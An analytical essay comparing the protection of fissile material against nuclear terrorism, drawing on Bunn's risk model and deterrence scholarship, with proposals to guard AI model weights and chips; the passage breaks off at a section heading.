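# Guarding fissile material instead of deterring terrorists: a model for securing AI weights and chips?

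## Fissile material, model weights and the case for comparing them

Policy against nuclear terrorism rests largely on the claim that a government can guard the material a terrorist group needs even when it can neither find nor threaten the group. A state that uses a nuclear weapon has cities and an army that its enemy can strike in return. A terrorist group may have neither, and its members may not expect to survive. But no such group has the industrial plant to make bomb-grade uranium or plutonium, so it must get the material from someone who already holds it. Bunn (2006) pointed out in *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles* that the material for a bomb is small and easy to smuggle. Once it has left its building it could be anywhere, so the best chance to stop the plot is before then.

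Some strategists now apply the same claim to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the case at the greatest length. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They worry that a group could use an advanced AI system to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid. The group would need either the system itself or the specialised chips to build and run one, so the three want governments and companies to guard both.

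### What a bomb needs

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, the split releases energy and more neutrons, and these go on to split further nuclei. In most materials the process dies out, because too many neutrons escape or end up in nuclei that do not split. The National Academies' *Physics and Technology of Nuclear-Explosive Materials* gives the threshold: an arrangement is critical when each fission causes exactly one more, and supercritical when it causes more than one. A weapon keeps its material below the threshold until the moment of use and then brings it above very fast. That takes enough of the right material in one place. Policy writers call this fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a nuclear explosion. (Physicists use the word for atoms that keep a reaction going with slow neutrons,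 as in most power reactors, which is a slightly different list.)

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope (kind of uranium atom) that a weapon needs. Nearly all the rest is U-238. Plants therefore have to enrich the uranium, which means raising the share of U-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by 1.3 percent, so an enrichment plant typically passes uranium gas through hundreds or thousands of very fast centrifuges, each of which separates them a little further. Power reactors commonly run on uranium with 3.5 to 5 percent U-235. Uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched uranium, or HEU, and weapon designers prefer 90 percent or more.

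Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside reactors when uranium absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant must then extract it from the spent fuel. Extracting plutonium is chemically easier than enriching uranium because it separates different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

HEU is more useful than plutonium to a group without a state's laboratories. Unlike plutonium, it works in the simpler of the two basic bomb designs. It is also so weakly radioactive that a thief could handle it with negligible exposure, while plutonium is more hazardous and harder to work with.

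Either way, most of the work of building a nuclear bomb is making the material. Bunn (2021) says this took more than 90 percent of the effort in the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first bombs, and adds that with enough material most states and even some terrorist groups could make at least a crude weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), also calls lack of material the main constraint on building a bomb. Existing stocks are nonetheless large, at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, an international panel of independent experts.

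### The Soviet stockpile after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, it left roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the official American history. Western governments worried first about the finished weapons. The Soviet military brought every short-range warhead back to Russia by May 1992, with no apparent losses.

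The material outside weapons was in a far worse state. In *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia* (MPC&A is material protection, control and accounting), the National Academies cited a late-1990s American estimate that Russia had 150 tonnes of plutonium and 1,200 tonnes of HEU. About half of each was outside weapons, as metal, oxide, solution and scrap, and more than 400 buildings needed better protection.

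Soviet nuclear security suited a police state. The borders were closed, nuclear workers received the best pay and goods in the country, and the KGB watched everyone, so a worker who stole uranium could neither leave nor meet a foreign buyer. Guards and fences were meant to keep out Western spies. An American intelligence assessment, the *Annual Report to Congress*, described insider theft of nuclear material under this system as "virtually unthinkable". Once the borders opened and the wages stopped, very little prevented the people who worked with the material from stealing it.

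Bunn writes that between 1992 and 1994, American laboratory experts and other visitors found fences with gaping holes and lockers of weapons-usable material secured by padlocks that a bolt-cutter could snap in seconds. Most buildings had no sensor to sound an alarm if someone walked out with plutonium. The seals on containers were often clay or wax, and any worker with the right stamp could break a seal, take material out and reseal the container.

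The paper records were no better, and at many sites nobody had checked in decades whether the containers still held what the ledger listed. Soviet accountants had designed the system to show that a plant met its production quota. Many plants simply recorded the difference between what went in and what came out as "lost to waste", which hid any theft. The National Academies also heard of plants that kept a reserve off the books in case they fell short of quota, and theft from such a reserve would not have shown up in the accounts.

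People stole nuclear material in the former Soviet Union in the early 1990s. In 1992 a worker at the Luch plant in Podolsk took 1.5 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent without anyone noticing. The next year a naval officer walked through a hole in a fence, broke the padlock on a shed and left with several kilograms of nuclear material. The military prosecutor concluded that "potatoes were guarded better". In 1994 nearly three kilograms of highly enriched uranium turned up in a parked car in Prague. By the end of that year an American intelligence committee had judged that no nuclear facility in the former Soviet Union had adequate safeguards.

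It is hard to say how close this came to disaster. The thefts and attempted thefts that Russian officials reported all involved much less material than a bomb requires, and at the end of the decade the National Academies knew of no confirmed case after 1994. But the records were so poor that the absence of reported losses was weak evidence that nothing had gone missing.

The best-known images of the period, of hungry guards and alarms without power, come mostly from the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Nuclear workers had already gone months without pay earlier in the decade, and the crisis made matters worse. The Belfer Center's *Fate of Loose Nukes*, a memo Bunn wrote that winter, lists sites where alarms, cameras and radiation detectors had all stopped because the power company cut off the electricity over unpaid bills. Guards left their posts to forage for food. At the Kurchatov Institute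 in Moscow, a building with 100 kilograms of HEU, potentially enough for several bombs, had no guard because the institute could not afford the $200 monthly salary.

The American response began in November 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved. Congress passed a measure by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million, taken from other defence projects, on helping the Soviet Union secure and dismantle its weapons. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed the agreement that let the work proceed in Russia in June 1992 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, 2022). Joint projects to protect Russian nuclear material did not begin until 1994, after long negotiations with Russian officials who had spent their careers keeping Americans out. The cooperation lasted about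 two decades before politics ended most of it.

### Weights and compute

These AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. Words or images go in as numbers, the function multiplies and adds them through many layers, and an answer comes out. The answer depends on billions of adjustable numbers inside the function, called the model's weights.

A new network's weights are random, so its output is nonsense. To train it, a developer feeds it an enormous amount of text and other data, measures the error in each prediction, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. After a vast number of these steps, the network can write software or answer chemistry questions. The resulting file of weights is, in effect, the finished model.

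Running the model is a separate job from training it. The weights stay fixed, and a computer loads them, takes in a user's request and works out the reply. Both jobs need compute, which means specialised chips and the processing they do. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. A single copy of the finished model can run on a small fraction of those chips, but serving millions of users, or letting the model work at length on hard problems, again takes a great many.

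This difference makes the file worth stealing. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for an international group of governments. Someone who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only chips to run them on. The research organisation RAND, in its work on protecting weights, describes an attacker who has them as having a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The company applies most of the restraints on an ordinary user by filtering requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on someone else's machine. The refusals that a developer trains into the model don't offer much protection either, because, as *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out, a little further training removes them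 easily and cheaply.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, which greatly helps researchers and small companies, but no one can recall them afterwards.

### How the comparison runs

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence against states and nonproliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors. A government that saw a rival racing for dominance through AI could sabotage the project by corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres, and this threat should discourage the rival from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Deterrence works by influencing an adversary's intentions, but rogue actors are less predictable than states, so nonproliferation aims to limit what they are able to do.

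The stated goal for chips is to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Three arguments support this. First, both are made through intricate and costly industrial processes that few can carry out. Second, the amount of compute largely determines how capable a model is, much as the amount of fissile material influences the force of a bomb. The reported correlation between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests is over 95 percent. Third, chips are physical objects, so governments can license their sale, track their location and stop smugglers, which they cannot do with an algorithm. The second argument needs a small update, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra compute at the time of use. Chips remain central, but more of the need for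 them now comes from running models.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat weights separately, as a matter of information security. Their precedent here is the secrets of weapons programmes, such as bomb designs or laboratory protocols for biological weapons. Once such a recipe becomes public it is, in their phrase, "irreversibly proliferated", and they argue that the same is true of the weights of a model that could help make such weapons. They want developers to vet their staff and limit access to the weights, and governments to agree never to allow the open release of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They want enough protection to stop a well-funded terrorist organisation, or an employee who leaks out of conviction. They do not ask for protection that would stop a superpower's spies, which they think implausible.

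In this scheme, chips correspond to uranium and weights to a secret, such as a weapon design. The distinction matters because governments protected uranium and weapon designs by different means, and a method that suits one may do little for the other. It is easy to miss because a stolen weights file seems so much like a stolen bomb core. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead compares chips to uranium and the training of a model to enrichment, which would make the weights the enriched product.

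The Non-Proliferation Treaty is mainly concerned with states that might build weapons, though Hendrycks and colleagues credit it with uniting the great powers to keep fissile material from terrorists. Each state remains responsible for protecting its own material against theft. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material under the treaty but has no legal authority over that protection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The Nunn-Lugar program, through which Washington helped Moscow safeguard uranium, is a closer model. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite it, arguing that Washington should urge Beijing to safeguard its chips for the same self-interested reason.

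The comparison is common among people who study AI policy, and so is the objection to it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found repeated comparisons between controlling the chip supply and controlling fissile material. Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands, and that software is hard to detect and easy to spread. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the comparison holds for chips, which inspectors can count and which come from a concentrated supply chain, but not for weights, which anyone with access can copy. It adds that border detectors can pick up nuclear material but not chips. That difference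 is real, though smaller for HEU, which is only weakly radioactive, than for plutonium.

Whether the strategy carries over to AI depends on whether chips and weights, considered separately, share four properties of bomb-grade uranium. First, the material is scarce, so a group that wants it has a limited number of places to get it. Second, it is hard to make, so a group that fails to steal it cannot produce its own instead. Third, a bomb uses it up, so one theft supplies at most a few weapons, and building more requires another theft. Fourth, it cannot be copied, so a thief who takes a kilogram leaves the owner a kilogram short, and a careful owner can discover the loss by weighing what is left.

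## Choosing between deterring the group and guarding the material

Guarding uranium and plutonium is slow and expensive, and it requires the cooperation of every country that holds them. Threatening the people who might use a bomb would be simpler if it worked. Threats of retaliation were the main protection against nuclear attack throughout the Cold War, and after September 11, 2001, American strategists had to decide whether such threats could also stop terrorists.

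Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, describe deterrence as a kind of bargain. A government threatens to make an attack costly and offers, often implicitly, to leave the adversary better off if it holds back. In deterrence by punishment, the cost is harm to something the adversary values. This works only if the adversary understands the threat and weighs costs against benefits. The government must also be able to harm something the adversary values more than the attack, and the adversary must believe it will be punished if it attacks but not otherwise.

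### Why punishment looked weak

In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the Bush administration declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy" whose fighters sought martyrdom and whose best protection was having no state. Trager and Zagorcheva, who quote the strategy, trace this pessimism to three arguments. The popular argument was that terrorists are irrational, so punishment would not deter them. Robert Pape, a political scientist who studied suicide attacks, argued that many are so highly motivated that they are willing to die, which leaves little to threaten them with. Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued that terrorists "lack a return address", so a government may have nobody to retaliate against.

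Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, adds that such groups own few assets that a government could destroy. Some also expect retaliation to help them by spreading hatred of the country that retaliates, so threatening it could make an attack more attractive.

The Bush administration's best-known conclusion from these doubts was that the United States should strike first, rather than that it should guard material. The fear that Saddam Hussein might give a weapon to terrorists became a main argument for invading Iraq in 2003. The administration did not really give up on deterrence either. *Wrestling with Deterrence* (Knopf, 2008) reviewed 22 strategy documents from the Bush years and found deterrence among the stated aims in all but one. Vice President Dick Cheney told marines in 2005 that terrorists had kept attacking because America had not hit back hard enough,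 which, as Knopf observes, makes sense only if a harder response would have deterred them.

### Whom a threat can still reach

Trager and Zagorcheva think the pessimists dismissed deterrence too early. They argue that although individual attackers may be irrational, groups usually rank their goals and choose the strategies that best advance them. A group whose members do not fear death may still fear for its cause, and a powerful state can damage that cause without finding the group's members.

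Trager and Zagorcheva's main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments accommodated some of its political aims and made clear that they would withdraw these concessions if it worked with al-Qaida or its regional ally Jemaah Islamiah. The Front therefore had something to lose. By contrast, Trager and Zagorcheva warn that using force against several groups at once gives them a common interest.

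This works for a movement with demands that a government can partly meet. It is hard to see what concession could have satisfied al-Qaida, or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that also sought nuclear material. The argument is more convincing for the people such groups rely on. A major attack takes long preparation, and the financiers, smugglers and allied movements who help are often less committed than the attackers. Morgan can hardly imagine worse targets for deterrence than the terrorists themselves, but also recommends threatening those who help them. However, Fisher (2007) argues in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values* that although deterring parts of a terrorist organisation may be possible in theory, the necessary policies would conflict with America's own values.

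A government can also deter by denial, which means making an attack look so unlikely to succeed that nobody tries it. Litwak (2016), in *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, counts most of the work against nuclear terrorism, including export controls and the physical protection of fissile material, as deterrence by denial.

A locked vault may discourage a group from attempting a theft, and it may also stop a group that tries anyway. The difference matters when choosing between deterring the group and guarding the material. Discouragement depends on the group's state of mind, so it faces the same objection as punishment, that people with enough motivation will accept a small chance of success. Physically stopping a theft doesn't depend on what the group believes. Strategists usually call this second effect defence, and it is the main reason to guard material against people whom threats may not deter.

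### Sponsors and careless states

States have known locations, so if a government gave a bomb to terrorists, the victims could retaliate against it, provided they could trace the bomb back to it. Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, estimated how likely the victims would be to trace it. They reasoned that a leader who did not care about retaliation would attack directly, so using terrorists as go-betweens makes sense only for a leader who does care and expects to stay anonymous.

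No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb, so Lieber and Press studied a decade of ordinary attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, a large academic record, and checked how often investigators had identified the group responsible. The rate rose with the number of deaths, from 40 percent for attacks that killed four people or fewer to 73 percent for those that killed at least a hundred. For attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally, it was 97 percent, or 36 attacks out of 37 according to *The Sham of All Fears* (Lieber and Press 2013), a summary of the article for a political science blog.

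After identifying the group, investigators must find its sponsor. For this step, Lieber and Press rely more on argument than on statistics. They argue that a leader would entrust a nuclear weapon only to a capable group with a long record of loyalty, and that such a relationship is hard to hide. The list of suspects would also be very short, because few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

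The 97 percent figure therefore covers less than it seems to. It comes from 37 attacks with conventional weapons, all in countries with excellent intelligence services, and it measures how often investigators found the attackers, not how often they found a state behind them. The reasoning behind it is still sensible. A nuclear explosion would set off the largest investigation in history, and investigators would not depend on nuclear forensics alone. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* explains that they usually solve terrorist attacks through telephone intercepts, informants and tips from allies.

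A reader of the blog asked whether a government might escape punishment by blaming a rogue officer. Press replied that no ruler would risk his country on the hope that his enemies would believe him and show mercy. He conceded that a real rogue commander might get hold of a bomb if a regime collapsed, a danger the study had not assessed. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, found the argument convincing but noted a similar gap in its assumption that the material comes from a state, since it could come from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad.

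A larger objection is that a terrorist group could steal fissile material and build a bomb without a state's help. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) accepts that no sane government would hand over a bomb, a conclusion it calls fairly obvious, but considers theft the more realistic danger. Lieber and Press had themselves written that enough material for a crude weapon could disappear in "the rounding error of the rounding error of global stocks". The government that lost the material might not know it was gone, and would not have made any decision that a threat could have changed.

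A state whose weapons are stolen still decided how well to guard them, and some strategists want to influence that decision. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* considers both how to discourage governments from giving weapons away and how to push them to tighten security against theft. Since North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, American policy has been to hold "fully accountable" any state that helps terrorists obtain nuclear weapons. The phrase is deliberately vague and does not commit the United States to retaliate. Litwak reports that extending the policy to states that were merely negligent is highly contentious, and Pakistan is the usual example.

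Keeping the threat of punishment vague can be useful, because a government that fears punishment for a theft has a reason to improve its security but also to keep foreign experts away from its weak sites and hide any loss it discovers. Litwak accepts that too much emphasis on punishment can discourage the cooperation that guarding requires, and he thinks policymakers can manage this tension but never resolve it. The American experts who found padlocked sheds in Russia in the 1990s were there as guests, and a threat of war would have made their visits difficult to arrange.

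### Bunn's model

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) combines theft, purchase and state supply in one calculation. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard and former White House adviser, wanted to make the assumptions explicit and see which policies would change the result most. He did not think anyone could calculate the risk reliably.

The calculation begins with the number of groups that want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. Bunn's example has two such groups. Each has a 30 percent chance per year of making a serious attempt to obtain a bomb or the material for one, which comes to 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. Each attempt follows one of four routes:

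| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five yields a weapon or enough material for one. The group must then produce a working bomb, which Bunn gives a 40 percent chance, and deliver and detonate it, which he gives 70 percent. The chance that a single attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is therefore

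0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

or 5.6 percent. The chance that it does not is 0.944. For several attempts, one multiplies 0.944 by itself once for each attempt to find the chance that they all fail, and subtracts the result from 1. With 0.6 attempts a year this gives

1 − 0.944^0.6 = 0.034

or 3.4 percent a year. Over a decade, with six attempts, it gives

1 − 0.944^6 = 0.29

or 29 percent. By coincidence, this was also the average answer when Senator Richard Lugar asked security experts in 2005 for the chance of a nuclear attack in the next ten years. Bunn puts the cost of a terrorist bomb at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade. Even a 1 percent risk per decade would mean an expected loss of $4 billion a year, which would justify a good deal of spending on prevention.

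Bunn calls these inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to substitute their own. Some have at least a little evidence behind them. He thinks no group belonged in the count before the late 1980s, when al-Qaida and Aum Shinrikyo began to take shape, and that one or two did by 2006. He gave the black market a large share because both groups tried it. The rate of attempts has weaker support. Bunn knew of only three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which would suggest that each group has a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying in a given year. He chose 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. With the lower rates, his formula gives a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent.

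In Bunn's model, threatening to punish state sponsors can reduce the risk only slightly. State supply accounts for only a twentieth of the successful attempts, so even a threat that stopped it entirely would lower the ten-year risk from 29 percent to 28. President Bush, by contrast, had said that rogue states were "clearly the most likely sources" of such weapons for terrorists.

The threat of retaliation still has value. Bunn gives requests to states a 5 percent chance of success because he expects governments to fear retaliation. If they did not, and half of such requests succeeded, the ten-year risk would be about 40 percent. His estimate therefore already includes much of the effect of deterring states, and the remaining risk comes mostly from theft and the trade in stolen goods.

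### Comparing two policies

Bunn then uses the model to test two policies. The first is better counterterrorism, which removes 20 percent of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed. The second is better security at nuclear sites, which halves the success rate of both kinds of theft and lowers the success rate of black-market purchases by 40 percent. The reduction is smaller for purchases because better site security doesn't protect material already stolen. Bunn also assumes that groups would notice the improvement and make 20 percent fewer attempts.

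| Policy | Attempts per year | Chance of an explosion per attempt | Ten-year risk by Bunn's formula | Ten-year risk as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 5.6% | 29% | 29% |
| Counterterrorism | 0.48 | 3.4% | 15% | 9.4% |
| Better security | 0.48 | 3.1% | 14% | 14% |

Counterterrorism is clearly the better policy in Bunn's printed calculation, apparently because of a slip. To make each attempt 40 percent less likely to succeed, he should multiply the chance per attempt, 0.056, by 0.6, which gives 0.034. He appears to have multiplied the chance per year, 0.034, instead and got 0.02. The yearly figure already accounts for the number of attempts, and the next line of his calculation accounts for it again, so the risk comes out too low.

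The rest of the paper supports this reading. The 29 percent and the 14 percent both follow from the formula, as does the 8 percent Bunn gets in another example by halving both every route's chance of success and the chance of building a working bomb. Only the counterterrorism result doesn't match the formula.

With the correction, the two policies are almost equally effective. Bunn's conclusion still holds, since he recommended both. Together they would reduce the ten-year risk to about 7 percent if their effects multiply. But nobody can use the model to show that either policy is better, because the percentages for each are hypothetical and slightly different ones would change the order. The case for guarding has to depend on which improvements governments can make.

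Bunn has good arguments for guarding the material. Its holders know where it is, while an intelligence service has to search for terrorists who are hiding, and a workshop that could build a crude bomb might look like any other machine shop. Security also varies widely because each country sets its own rules. In 2006, some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Thieves will prefer such places, so a modest investment in a few of the worst sites could reduce the chance of theft by much more than half.

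Guarding the material has limits, because a group may respond to better security by recruiting more people, buying better weapons or corrupting more insiders, and nobody knows how capable it could become. Protection against a large, well-armed team with several accomplices inside would be expensive. Bunn also notes that terrorists can operate more freely in some countries than in others, so a site in Pakistan needs more protection than an identical site in Canada.

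The example for better security also shows that someone who believes nothing deters terrorists can still accept most of the argument for guarding. If groups made just as many attempts as before, the risk would still fall from 29 percent to about 17. The discouraging effect of stronger security accounts for only the last three points of the reduction.

### The sceptics, and the absence of an attack

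Some scholars think the debate exaggerates the danger of nuclear terrorism. Graham Allison of Harvard wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade was "more likely than not", but the political scientist John Mueller put the chance at around one in three billion, according to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017). A chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, criticises the assumption, common after September 11, that a group which had succeeded with box cutters might soon advance to nuclear weapons.

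Estimates differ wildly partly because they divide the plot into different numbers of steps. Bunn and Mueller both multiply the chances of success at each stage. If a group has a one-in-three chance of overcoming each of twenty obstacles, this method puts its overall odds at about one in 3.5 billion. Bunn uses only three stages: getting the material, making the bomb and delivering it. A longer list is not necessarily more accurate, because simple multiplication treats the obstacles as independent. A group with the skill and money to overcome the first ten has a better than average chance at the eleventh.

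Downes and Hobbs object to putting any number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. An insurer can estimate a young driver's chance of crashing from records of many crashes, but there are no cases of nuclear terrorism, and the most similar events are too few and too different to offer much guidance. They call this a "virtual risk" and compare it to an invasion by hostile aliens. That comparison goes too far, since groups have tried to buy uranium and thieves have stolen it, but they are right that Bunn's 29 percent is a judgement rather than a measurement.

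Downes and Hobbs more specifically criticise Bunn for assuming values that his model should calculate. How often a group will try the black market depends on its plans, its resources and its opinion of the security it faces. A good model would work this out from the group's situation, but Bunn enters 30 percent. He also acknowledges that terrorists adapt, but his formula has no term for it, so it cannot show how they do. After airports installed metal detectors, for example, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and a similar number of people died. Downes and Hobbs still value the model as a way to organise an argument, and the comparison of policies above uses it for that purpose.

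The lack of an attack is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems, because it would be likely even if the danger were serious. If Bunn's estimate of a 5.6 percent chance of success per attempt is correct, and terrorists made between three and six attempts in the fifteen years before he wrote, the chance that none of them led to an explosion would be between 71 and 84 percent.

Twenty more years have passed without a nuclear terrorist attack. The chance of that is about one half at Bunn's rate of 3.4 percent a year, and close to one if the true risk is close to zero. Someone who thought the two views equally likely in 2006 should therefore now consider the sceptical view about twice as likely as Bunn's. This doesn't refute Bunn's estimate, and even this shift is probably too large, because governments spent billions of dollars securing and removing nuclear material during those years.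 If that work succeeded, it reduced the risk below Bunn's starting figure and may partly explain the absence of attacks.

The attempts are more informative, because a group can fail long before it has a bomb. Neither al-Qaida nor Aum Shinrikyo managed to buy nuclear material. By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded eighteen confirmed seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium or plutonium, but Bunn found no sign of a genuine buyer in any known case. He also knew of no confirmed terrorist attack clearly meant to steal such material. The closest cases were a 1977 attack on an American nuclear weapons base in Germany, which the base commander did not believe was an attempted theft, and terrorist reconnaissance of Russian warhead stores in 2001.

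All this suggests that Bunn's inputs, especially the 20 percent for the black market, may be too high. He admits the possibility but points out that police are least likely to catch competent thieves with real buyers. Few groups seem to have tried, those we know of did not get far, and the risk is probably lower than 29 percent a decade. Guarding the worst sites could still be worth the money even if the risk were a small fraction of that.

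### Groups that would misuse AI

The argument against relying on deterrence for a group like Aum Shinrikyo applies as well to AI as it did to uranium, because the group's willingness to die does not depend on the weapon. But more kinds of people could do serious harm with AI than could build a nuclear bomb. For example, criminals could use it to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom. They want to live and spend the money, so the threat of prison can deter some of them if they think the police will find them.

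Finding the attackers may be difficult. Lieber and Press's 97 percent figure comes from attacks in which people died at a known time and place. An engineered virus might spread for weeks before anyone realised it was an attack, and a hacker can work through computers in several countries. Governments would presumably still search harder the more people died, but they might not succeed as often.

Suppliers are easier to threaten. The companies that develop frontier models and sell advanced chips have offices, bank accounts and shareholders, and their governments can fine them or take them to court without going to war. Litwak's tension between punishment and cooperation applies to them too, because a company that expects ruinous penalties for losing its weights has a reason to conceal a theft when others most need to know about it. When a developer publishes its weights, there is no longer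 a short list of suspects. Investigators might discover which model the attackers used, but this would not lead them to a sponsor, because anyone could have downloaded it.

The number of groups may also change. Bunn could assume two because a nuclear plot takes money, time and rare skills. If an AI system can provide some of the skill, smaller and poorer groups become dangerous, and intelligence services have many more people to watch. That makes guarding more attractive than counterterrorism, as long as guarding keeps the capability from these groups. In Bunn's model, a group that fails on all four routes has no other way to get uranium. But a group that cannot steal one company's AI model may be able to use another's, or download a free one that is only slightly less capable, and then the first company's security will have made little difference.

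## Finding an input scarce enough to guard

Before a government pays to guard anything, it needs to find a bottleneck, meaning an input that an attack requires, that attackers cannot make themselves, and that few people hold. Fissile material has met all three conditions for eighty years. Each candidate in AI meets some of them, usually only for a short time.

### Why uranium and plutonium qualified

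Making the fissile material was most of the work in the Manhattan Project, and the rest has become easier since. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, notes that the principles of the bomb, which scientists in the 1940s had to work out, are now widely known. He cites the Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of the US Congress, which judged that a small group with no access to secret documents could possibly design and build a crude device.

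Since no such group could make its own uranium, Bunn concludes that governments can prevent nuclear terrorism if they tightly control existing stocks. This holds no matter how many groups want a bomb or how much they know about building one.

In 2009 dozens of countries had plutonium or HEU, and about 130 research reactors still used HEU as fuel, but someone could draw up a list of these places and work through it. Guards must protect more than the best material, since Bunn points out that HEU well below the 90 percent enrichment that designers prefer still works if the builder uses somewhat more of it. There is still a lower limit on enrichment, because no design will make the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel explode.

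Uranium enrichment has become somewhat easier since the Second World War, but it still takes the resources of a state. Modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that the wartime plants consumed, which helped countries such as Pakistan enrich their own uranium.

Four things in AI might play the role of fissile material: the weights of a capable model, the chips, the know-how for building models, and some physical input that an attacker still needs after getting the AI's advice. The clearest example of the last is made-to-order DNA, which a laboratory could use to build a virus.

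| Input | Who holds it | Could a small group make it? | Could an attack do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Known sites in a few dozen countries | No | No, if the weapon is a nuclear bomb |
| Weights of a frontier model | The developer and the data centres that run it | No, but others can soon make an equivalent | Yes, once another model is good enough |
| AI chips | Few manufacturers, very many owners | No | No, but running a copy may take only a few |
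| Know-how | Researchers and engineers, in their files and heads | Sometimes, by rediscovering it | Yes, if the group has a finished model |
| Made-to-order DNA | Commercial suppliers in many countries | Some, with the right equipment | Yes, unless the plan is to build a pathogen from its sequence |

### Many chips to train, few to run

Chips are most like uranium when they are being manufactured. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He notes that a handful of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips. These factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print circuits. New ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, so no terrorist group will make its own chips, and few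 governments could.

Guarding chips is difficult because an attacker who steals a model needs far fewer of them than one who trains it. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the most common kind of AI chip), while a few GPUs in a single cluster can run the finished model. A government that wants to stop a small group from training a frontier model can look for something the size of a warehouse, but to stop the group from running a stolen one, it would have to track equipment that fits in a cupboard or that the group rents by the hour.

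Consumer hardware can also run capable models. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI found that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on standard tests.

Guarding chips could still restrict an attacker whose plan requires a lot of computation after training. Barnett observes that if a dangerous result requires enough of this computation, only large clusters may be able to produce it. A group with eight chips could ask a stolen model for advice, but it could not run thousands of copies to search for software flaws day and night.

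Weights have nearly the opposite profile. Only the developer and its hosting partners hold the weights of an unpublished frontier model, which makes them easier to guard at first. But Barnett estimates that the weights of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly. He doubts that a government could ever prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a model. A thief also doesn't need a particular model's weights if another model would help as much, and the number of adequate substitutes grows every year.

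### The falling threshold

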